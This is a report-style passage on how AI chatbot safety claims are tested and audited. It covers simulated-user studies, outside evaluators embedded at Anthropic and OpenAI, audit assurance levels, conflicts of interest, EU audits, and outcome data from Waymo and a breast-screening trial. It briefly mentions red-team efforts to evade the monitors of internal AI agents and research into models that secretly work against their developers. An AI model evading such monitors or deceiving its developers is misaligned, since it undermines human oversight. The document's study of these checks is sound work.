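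Anthropic's objection is plausible. An app that searches the web or directs users to an official voting site can give the current registration deadline, while a model without those features may repeat an old one. This difference could matter much more for questions about voting than for a conversation about delusions, so Transluce's finding does not settle the dispute. The nonprofit's reply addresses the objection directly, but how convincing it is depends on how many questions the testers repeated and what they counted as comparable.

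Suppose testers collected 50 answers by each route and the safeguards reduced the true error rate from 33% to 20%. The expected difference would be only six or seven wrong answers, and chance alone could produce a gap that large. The testers could publish both sets of answers, with dates, to show how close the results were. Anthropic could replace "may have been inactive" with a list of the safeguards that were off, which only it can easily provide, and evidence of how much they improve voting answers.

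### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

In a test with simulated users, one model stands in for the user and another for the expert judge, and researchers have to check both. SIM-VAIL, a framework for testing chatbots on mental health, is a useful example because *Nature Medicine* published the reviewers' objections to it.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues first described SIM-VAIL in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (February 2026). They combined five vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky action, to create 30 types of simulated user. Each type held three conversations with each of nine models, 810 in total. Concerning behaviour tended to increase as the conversations went on, most steeply with users simulating mania or psychosis.

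At that stage, the evidence for the judge was that its scores closely matched a second model's and that a psychiatrist on the team had checked it. The journal's editors and reviewers wanted broader checks. The version published in August, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), added a study with 27 clinicians. The journal's *Peer Review File* gives the main results. The simulated messages averaged 4.14 out of 5 for realism across 491 ratings. The judge's safety scores correlated at 0.49 with the clinicians' scores, compared with 0.41 between clinicians who rated the same exchange.

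#### What the clinicians' ratings establish

A judge could agree with a clinician more closely than two clinicians agree with each other, so the research team sets the judge's ceiling too low by using the agreement between clinicians. Both clinicians' ratings may contain errors, whereas a perfect judge's would contain none. If the clinicians' errors are independent, a perfect judge would have a correlation of √0.41, or about 0.64, with a single clinician. The actual judge reached 0.49, which implies a correlation of about 0.77 (0.49 ÷ 0.64) with the view that the clinicians share. This is respectable for such a difficult task, but the judge could still make many individual mistakes.

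A high correlation would also not reveal a consistently lenient judge. If the judge rated every reply two points safer than it should, the correlation would stay the same. This is a particular concern when a model judges others from its own family. A Claude model was the main judge in SIM-VAIL, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best scores in the February version. One reviewer thought Claude rated its own responses as less concerning than GPT-5.2 did. Steel and colleagues avoided this problem by using judges from a company whose products they were not testing.

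The realism score is fair evidence that single messages sound plausible, but it doesn't show whether whole conversations developed as real ones would. The clinicians who gave the ratings saw one message and one reply at a time, and they knew that an AI model had written the message, according to their instructions in the supplement to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. Only 11 of the 27 clinicians disclosed a specialty, and none of those listed psychiatry.

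In an example from Kirgis and colleagues, a simulated user reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital, apparently while chatting with ChatGPT the whole time. Each message might have seemed realistic on its own. A stricter check would show clinicians whole conversations, some simulated and some from real users who had given permission, and ask them to identify the simulated ones.

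#### What remains unproven

SIM-VAIL instructs the simulated user to steer the conversation towards a goal, such as getting the chatbot to agree that skipping therapy is wise. The scores therefore measure how well a model resists persistent pressure. Some real users apply such pressure, but many change the subject, leave partway through or come back a week later.

The conversations lasted at most ten turns, and one reviewer noted that some real users exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot. The reviewer also warned that the apps may remember earlier chats and adapt to the user, which the API versions in the study did not do. Kirgis and colleagues used the real app but chose temporary chats, so they could not test the effect of memory either. Memory could make a chatbot more cautious after a user discloses suicidal thoughts, or lead it to treat a delusion from an earlier chat as fact.

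Transluce has better evidence of realism than SIM-VAIL because it compared its simulated users with data from real use. But simulated users can match real people in style and subject without provoking the same failures. The important test is whether a model that does worse with simulated users also does worse with real ones. OpenAI's simulated and live results for GPT-5.6 did not match, which gives some reason to doubt this.

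A provider could investigate this by ranking its last five or six models twice, once by their scores with simulated users and once by their rate of bad responses in real conversations. If the two rankings largely matched, outsiders would have good reason to trust simulated users for comparing models, even if the percentages were far too high. Until then, simulated users are most useful for finding failures and detecting large changes between versions.

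### What would make API results count for the app

An API result is evidence about the app if the provider shows that the two are close enough for the claim in question. The provider first has to disclose which model the app uses, and it should publish which version each type of account gets and the dates when that changes. With this information, Steel and colleagues could have tried to test the matching model through ChatGPT's API. OpenAI also sends some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before answering, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot test this switching at scale.

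The provider should also list what each route includes, such as hidden instructions, filters, memory, web search and crisis banners. Then it should run the same simulated users through both routes in the same week and publish the failures for each behaviour separately, because an average could hide that the app handles suicide better than the API but delusions worse. The samples have to be fairly large. If 10% of 400 conversations failed on each route, the margin of error on the difference would be about four percentage points, so the app's true failure rate could still be noticeably higher than the API's. The provider should repeat the comparison whenever it changes the model or the layers around it, because an update can reverse a result within weeks.

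Kirgis and colleagues ask companies to offer an API that reproduces the app as closely as possible. It could include the app's filters and memory, and a setting for teenagers' accounts. Researchers could then hold thousands of conversations with something close to the real service, and check a small sample by hand in the app to make sure the two still matched. They would still need real accounts to test age prediction and parental alerts.

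## Auditors and evaluators with inside access

Testers with ordinary accounts can show how a chatbot answers them, but they cannot find out how the company calculated a published rate, whether a filter was running for every user, or which failures the company left out of its count. To check these things, outside auditors need to read the company's logs, code and internal messages.

An auditor checks a company's claims against stated criteria and gives an opinion on them. AI companies more often use the looser term "evaluator" for outsiders who investigate a question without giving a formal opinion. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both arranged for evaluators to work inside their companies, mainly on the models and the companies' own use of them rather than on the safety features of the consumer apps.

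### What the records can reveal

Suppose a company announces that its service missed 10% of suicidal crises over the past 90 days. There were 1,000 crises, spread evenly over the period. A faulty update switched the crisis detector off for nine days, so the service missed all 100 crises on those days. On the other 81 days it missed 90 of 900. The company reports 10% because it treats the nine days as an outage and excludes them, but users experienced a rate of 19%, or 190 missed crises out of 1,000.

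An outside tester who opened an account afterwards would find the detector working, but an auditor could discover the gap by comparing the dates in the company's calculation with its record of software changes. The auditor could also see from that record whether a filter ran for everyone. Companies often release a feature to a small share of users first, or leave out some languages and older versions of the app, so a company can accurately say that its service has a filter even when most messages never pass through it.

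Finding failures that a company left off its incident list requires a different check. Financial auditors confirm that an entry in a company's accounts is real by tracing it to a receipt, but they find missing entries by starting from the receipts. An auditor of a chatbot would likewise start from raw material such as complaints, support emails and reviewers' decisions, and check whether each failure reached the incident list. If 10 of 200 randomly chosen complaints about missed crises were absent from the list, it would probably be missing about 5% of such complaints. Even if all 200 were there, up to 1.5% could be missing by the rule of three. Many users never complain, so the auditor would also have to read conversations that no program had flagged, which the audit of Ash did not do.

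Auditors with inside access can also test a detector by trying to evade it. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has done this at Anthropic and OpenAI. In each case, one or two researchers spent three weeks trying to get past the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents, and METR reports that they found new vulnerabilities both times. Auditors could test parental alerts the same way, by entering known disclosures on test accounts and following each one through the detector, the reviewers' queue and the notification system.

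### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much. They designed the levels for developers of "frontier" systems, meaning those no more than a year behind the most capable.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the audit can establish | Recommended for |
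|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | Properties of that system, if the information is right | All frontier developers, as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole | Risks from the company's practices as well as its systems | The companies closest to the state of the art, as a near-term goal |
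| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted across the company's systems and processes | The same, with greater confidence | Research and early pilots, since it is not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Checks continuously, with methods meant to withstand deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything significant | Research and later pilots, since it is not yet feasible |

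Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice, so even their baseline would be an improvement for most companies.

An AAL-1 auditor checking the invented claim of 10% missed crises might receive the company's definition of a crisis, its calculation and a set of labelled conversations. The auditor could rerun the calculation, test the detector and confirm that 10% follows from the data. But if the company had already removed the nine days of the outage from the data, the auditor would probably not notice.

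At AAL-2, the auditor could draw a sample from the raw logs, read the record of software changes and interview the people who review alerts. These checks would probably expose the outage, and could also show who decided to leave those days out and whether anyone at the company objected.

An AAL-3 auditor would no longer assume that the logs were complete, and might want monitoring in place before the 90 days began. An AAL-4 auditor would have to rule out that the company had altered the logs or given test accounts better service than other accounts. Volkswagen carried out a similar deception when it sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running.

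AAL-2 seems the right target for most claims about consumer features. A flattering number is more likely to come from a convenient definition or exclusion than from forged logs, and those choices usually leave traces in documents and people's memories. AAL-3's extra work would make more sense where a company had already misled an auditor.

The proposal fits consumer products in other ways. It covers risks such as addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm. Because companies change their systems so often, Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one of them is no longer met. A finding about parental alerts, for example, could lapse when the company introduces a new detector or the reviewers' queue grows longer.

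Several of the paper's many authors work at METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, which would gain work and influence if audits became normal. But the authors propose rules that would constrain these organisations, including financial disclosure and waiting periods for staff who move between AI companies and auditors. They also want a body, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

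### METR's work at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to criminals. Evaluators will therefore see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, office space and access to internal tools.

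METR decides what to publish. Anthropic says it cannot veto a report, in a statement quoted by Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed.

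#### The November assessment

The first major results were published under looser terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on 5 November, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other AI developers move faster.

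The work began on 12 August, two months before the announcement, which may be why the terms were broader. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, and used about fifteen interviews and internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for analysing data.

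METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. Outsiders cannot check this estimate properly because they lack some of the evidence METR saw, a problem summed up by the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which shows readers where they have to trust METR.

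#### What private access added

METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, using both the public version and a private one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers.

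The difference matters because Anthropic uses such figures to judge whether it has reached an early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

A product claim could mislead in the same way. A company that privately estimated it missed 9.8% of crises, with a plausible range of 7% to 14%, could announce that it misses "fewer than one in ten". An auditor who had seen the estimate and its range could correct that impression without publishing any conversations.

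METR has criticised Anthropic openly despite depending on it for access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey about the use of AI models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

But evaluators with inside access can still have to rely on the company's word. For a review in October 2025, METR asked Anthropic to fill in a checklist confirming assumptions the assessment depended on, and could not publish the answers. A company's signed answer is useful evidence, since a false one could embarrass the company or do it more serious harm, but it is much weaker than a record the evaluator found independently.

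#### Little about the consumer app

None of this work tests whether Claude's app protects its users. METR's publications up to 5 November 2026 mostly concern dangerous capabilities, sabotage by AI systems, the speed of AI research and the monitoring of agents. No title on its list concerns a consumer app. The October access might allow METR to examine one, but checking the rate at which an app misses users in crisis would also require clinicians and experience with health data privacy.

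Accenture, Anthropic's other main evaluator, comes a little closer. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists tests of model safeguards as part of the consulting firm's work and presents the firm's knowledge of how businesses use AI as an advantage. That knowledge is less relevant to a teenager using a chatbot. Anthropic also acknowledges in the announcement that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

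### OpenAI's pilot and the White House accord

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and other AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. As worded, a company could meet that pledge by partnering with an evaluator who sees and publishes very little.

OpenAI presents its own programme as fulfilling the accord. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. They will focus on models during training and on how the company uses them internally, so the pilot will not show whether ChatGPT alerts parents.

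NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Chief executive Sam Altman had said in September that outside evaluators would get employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and accepts that the pilot plausibly meets the accord, but not that it meets Altman's pledge. Transluce also says its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee.

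#### The terms in detail

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the conditions of access. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. They can examine selected tests, transcripts and models, including at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

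OpenAI also approves individual staff members and can request redactions of "intellectual property and other non-public information". Almost anything an insider learns is non-public, so this category is far wider than the categories Anthropic set in October. Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models. The full version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than management has a chance to act on it.

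Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential to the agreement. OpenAI cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Under a further rule, Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. This is sensible because an employee may be mistaken, and formal confirmation is better evidence than a casual remark. But the rule also gives management some control over whether Apollo can publish the kind of remark an auditor most needs, such as "we stopped counting those cases in May". Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain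 how this limits its conclusions. An auditor of a product could often avoid the problem by using the remark as a lead and finding the change in the records.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessors that OpenAI had already published in September, including time to fix problems before findings are published. A delay is reasonable when a report would teach people how to defeat a safeguard. It is harder to justify when parents are relying on alerts that do not arrive, because they could take other precautions if they knew.

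### AEF-1 and the open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has tried to standardise such terms. Its AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. For example, the company being evaluated must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. The standard also includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results.

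Transluce's mental-health evaluation of August 2026 was an early use of the AEF-1 standard. METR also used AEF-1 for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on AI agents inside the companies that took part. Transluce published a contract template as well, which lets readers see who could have delayed or changed the report instead of relying on the evaluator's summary of the conditions in a checklist. The next evaluator can ask for the same terms, and a company that refuses has to explain why it gave them to someone else.

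More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, went further in an open letter on 18 September. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent, keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the company.
- Each company admits several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them report their disagreements.
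- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, subject only to a time-limited redaction process that protects specified interests, such as security and privacy.
- Companies do not retaliate over unflattering findings, and funding continues after them.
- Evaluators get access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

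The arrangements so far meet only some of these conditions. Anthropic's October terms for METR come closest, while OpenAI's pilot falls short on access and includes much broader redaction rights. Accenture would probably fail the first condition because it already had a commercial partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to large businesses.

The exception for customer data protects users, but it makes product claims harder to check, because a rate of missed crises is calculated from that data. Auditors would need a separate arrangement, such as the user consent and removal of identifying details that Slingshot AI relied on for its audit of Ash. Without one, an evaluator with nearly all of an employee's access could still be unable to check the rate of missed crises, which is the number parents care about.

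#### Gaps in the conflict rules

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 fails to catch serious conflicts of interest. One question on the AEF-1 checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company or its direct competitors. Someone who left the company last month, recently consulted for it or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about recent years as well; PNAS, for instance, counts interests from the previous 48 months.

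This criticism is fair, and Bak-Coleman gives examples. One of the evaluators in METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist answer was still no. METR disclosed the talks elsewhere in its report, which was more than the standard required. Disclosure lets readers discount the result, but the evaluator still had a reason to please a prospective employer, a problem METR could have avoided by taking that person off the assessment.

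Transluce's mental-health evaluation is another example. One of its authors had earlier advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to the safety documentation for GPT-4o. Readers should have known this from the checklist. There is little sign that this connection helped OpenAI, however, because GPT-4o was among the models that did badly.

AEF-1 also bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar that company's competitors from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow the assessment to continue. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and an investment alone does not show that it does. He makes a similar complaint about evaluators' donors, who can hold undisclosed stakes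 in AI companies. A donor with a large holding in Anthropic would gain from a reassuring report whether or not Anthropic paid for it.

People involved in the Forum had answered Bak-Coleman's earlier post by pointing him to AEF-1, and his second post responds to them. Most of the gaps he identifies would be easy to close. The checklist could cover the past four years and any current discussions about jobs, and ask evaluators to name large donors with stakes in the industry.

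His point about future access is harder to address with a checklist. An evaluator who depends on being invited back has a reason to be lenient even if the company applies no pressure. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) flatly concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He adds that METR has too few staff, and quotes its acknowledgement that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. He compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw.

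METR was willing to say that Anthropic had not supported a conclusion, which is evidence against the strongest version of this argument. But this does not show what a less dependent evaluator would have written, and the November redactions illustrate how little METR can do when Anthropic withholds evidence from the public.

### Yearly audits under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires a yearly independent audit of platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them as "very large". The company chooses and pays the auditor, but it cannot hire a firm that has sold it certain other services in the past year or agree to a fee that depends on the result.

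The law can apply to chatbots in two ways. The Commission can designate a chatbot or its search feature directly. OpenAI has reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature, well above the threshold for designation. A designated platform's duties can also cover a chatbot built into it. In January 2026, for example, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding the chatbot Grok.

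The Commission designated the first platforms in April 2023, and their first audit reports appeared 19 months later, in November 2024. On the same timetable, a chatbot designated at the start of 2026 would not have a published audit until August 2027.

Auditors give a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each legal duty, and then an overall opinion. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, and several large platforms received that result in the first round. A negative overall opinion is weak evidence by itself about how safe a platform is, because either a defect in an advertising database or a failure to protect children could cause it. The conclusions on individual duties are more useful, as are the auditor's recommendations, which the platform must answer in writing.

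Even these audits mostly check whether the company followed the law, for example by assessing risks to minors and taking reasonable steps against them. Such an audit could find that OpenAI had diligently examined the danger of missed alerts without the auditor establishing how many alerts the company missed. To support a claim about the product, the auditor would have to test that claim directly.

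### Who pays, chooses and publishes

| | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who sets the criteria | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR takes no fee; Anthropic supplied free AI use | Anthropic | METR for its own estimates, Anthropic for the thresholds in its risk reports | METR, after any redactions by Anthropic |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | Transluce, within a subject and access agreed with OpenAI | Transluce, after any redactions and only on released models |
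| Digital Services Act audit | The platform | The platform, within legal limits | EU law | The platform, which must publish but may remove confidential parts |
| Common Sense Media's test | Common Sense Media, whose funders include OpenAI | Common Sense Media | Common Sense Media | Common Sense Media |

Refusing a fee removes one obvious incentive for an evaluator to favor the company, but the company still chooses which evaluators get access. Anthropic does pay Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that when Anthropic announced the arrangement, it also said pooled or government funding would be better.

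Good evidence for that view comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment, economists led by Esther Duflo randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central pool and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone. A fund for AI audits could adopt all of these changes, with AI companies contributing according to their number of users and an outside body assigning the auditors.

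Inside access would still need a legal basis. Companies listed on a stock exchange also pay their auditors, but they cannot respond to a bad opinion by skipping the next year's audit. Anthropic and OpenAI could stop using their present evaluators after a bad report and have no evaluation the next year, though this would do some harm to their reputations.

### An opinion on a product claim

An audit opinion should quote the exact claim and apply to a named service, version and period. It also has to explain how the auditor obtained the evidence, because a sample chosen by the company supports much less than one the auditor drew. For the invented claim about missed crises, it might read:

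> The company states that its chatbot missed 10% of suicidal crises among US users in the 90 days to 30 September 2026. In our opinion this statement is misleading, because it leaves out nine days when the detector was off. We estimate that the service missed 19% of crises (95% interval: 14% to 25%). We drew our own sample from the message logs, including conversations that the detector had not flagged, and clinicians read it without knowing which conversations had led to a crisis banner. We did not verify that the logs were complete. This opinion does not cover voice conversations, because the company refused us access to them. An independent fund paid us. The company removed two passages about the detector's design from this report, and our conclusion does not depend on them. The opinion lapses when the company changes the detector or the chatbot's model.

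The wording of an auditor's conclusion matters because accountants distinguish an opinion that a statement is right from the weaker finding that nothing came to their attention to suggest it is wrong. An auditor can reach the weaker finding after a few interviews and a look at the company's spreadsheet. If a company advertised its crisis detection as "independently audited" on that basis, most parents would assume that someone had counted the crises the system missed.

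The auditor also needs to decide, before seeing the data, how large an error would matter. If a company reported a rate of 10% and the true rate were 10.4%, it would be pedantic to call the figure misleading. But if the company had promised to stay below 10%, it would have broken its promise. At a true rate of 10.4%, a simple random sample would need to include more than 22,000 crises to shrink the margin of error to 0.4 percentage points. For most services, the auditor would have to conclude that the evidence cannot show whether the rate is above or below the limit.

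## Outcomes in driverless taxis, breast screening and chatbot trials

Even if an auditor confirmed that OpenAI alerted 60% of the parents it should have, the teenagers might be no safer. For an alert to prevent harm, a parent has to read it, respond well and find help in time. Some parents will respond with anger, and some teenagers will stop confiding in ChatGPT or switch to a chatbot that sends no alerts. A count of alerts shows only that the feature operates. To show that it reduces harm, researchers need to count cases of harm and estimate how many would have occurred without the feature. They have such data on a large scale for driverless taxis and breast screening, but hardly any for chatbots.

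### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo reports that its taxis drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. That is about 180 crashes instead of the roughly 1,020 expected at the human rate, or 82% fewer.

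An injury crash is one that hurts anyone, inside or outside the car, regardless of fault. The miles include trips without a passenger but exclude freeway driving. Waymo takes the human benchmark from police crash records and traffic data for passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road in the same areas. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. It also raises the human figure because, by a national estimate, 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police.

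Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the benchmark even without the second adjustment, which corrects for underreporting. If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, the true number is about 1.47 times the police count. Removing the adjustment would lower the benchmark from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. They also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, a comparison that Waymo does not adjust for underreporting.

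The reduction varies by type of crash, from 97% for single-vehicle crashes to 48% for rear-end collisions, where the other driver is often the one who fails to stop. There were 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, or about three instead of 58. Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough.

#### What outsiders can recompute

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes that happen while a car is driving itself or within 30 seconds afterwards. The rule at first covered almost any physical contact, but in June 2025 the agency raised the threshold for minor damage closer to what drivers must report to the police. The agency can also act against companies that leave out information, and in 2024 it announced a settlement with Cruise, a rival of Waymo's, for failing to report fully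 on a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

The rule does not require companies to report miles driven, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate only if a company volunteers its mileage. Waymo does, and its downloadable files list the federal report number of each crash, so outsiders can check which crashes it counted.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), made their own comparison in *Rise of the machines*. They started with 1,692 federal crash records from several companies, of which 977 described separate incidents. They read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers.

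| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Waymo crashes counted as injury crashes | Any with an alleged injury | Those with an injury that a person would probably report to the police |
| Human benchmark | Police records, weighted towards Waymo's districts and raised for unreported injuries | Police records for the whole urban area |
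| Reduction in injury crashes | 82% | 81% |
| Human injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 |

The two overall results agree closely, although the second is based on only 14 injury crashes. The severity of another seven crashes was unknown. If all seven caused injuries, and none of the human drivers' crashes of unknown severity did, the reduction would still be about 72%.

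The benchmarks for San Francisco differ by a factor of five. Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's benchmark reflects the dense streets where its taxis spend most of their time. Against the lower benchmark, Waymo's present San Francisco rate of 0.67 would be about 47% lower than that of human drivers, rather than 90%. That comparison understates Waymo's advantage, because the 0.67 includes minor injuries that Teoh and colleagues would have left out. But it shows how much the result for a single city depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with.

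The IIHS study is only partly independent of Waymo. It uses Waymo's own mileage figures and crash descriptions, some of the latter redacted, and two of its authors had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. But an honest mistake in the mileage is very unlikely to explain the 82% reduction, because Waymo would have to have overstated its miles more than fivefold to erase it.

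#### What critics dispute

Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, which Streetsblog (2026) suggests may reflect inconsistent reporting. The data support this explanation. More than half of human drivers' crashes recorded in San Francisco involved an injury, compared with under a third in Phoenix, so San Francisco's police probably record fewer minor crashes.

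A more basic objection is that the average human driver is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so it cannot calculate a crash rate for them. To match Waymo, such drivers would need to have less than a fifth of the average number of injury crashes, even though other people cause some of the crashes they are in. That seems unlikely, but the data cannot rule it out. Quartz (2026) also objects that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance.

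Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, points out that Waymo's software keeps changing, so many of the miles came from versions no longer in use. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) also quotes his view that robotaxis must be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. Separate figures for each version would only partly solve the problem of changing software. At the current rate, a new version would have about seven injury crashes in its first 10 million miles (95% interval roughly 3 to 14). That would be enough to show that it had a lower crash rate than the human benchmark, but not that it was as safe as the previous version.

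#### The freeway suspension and the recalls

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had also paused them after similar incidents in May and gradually resumed them from late July, but its corrections had not stopped the cars from entering construction zones.

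The 82% figure could not have captured this problem. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, so there was no crash to count. Even a fatal crash in the closure would not have changed the figure, because it excludes freeways. An average also does not show how software fails. If a fleet's software misreads a barrier, its cars can repeat the mistake wherever they meet similar roadworks, while a single driver who misreads it is a danger only in one place.

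Recalls are another record of known hazards that a low crash rate can hide. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026) reported two new recalls. A regulator can reasonably accept that Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on city streets and still keep the cars off freeways.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

Waymo has to adjust its benchmark because its cars and human drivers differ in where and when they drive. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by assigning people to groups at random. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme to groups.

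For half the women, two radiologists read each X-ray, which is the standard method. For the other half, AI software determined whether one or two radiologists should read each X-ray and helped them find suspicious areas. If hospitals had chosen whether to use the software, those that used it might have had better radiologists or younger patients. Random assignment makes such differences small in a group this large, including those that nobody thought to measure.

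| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

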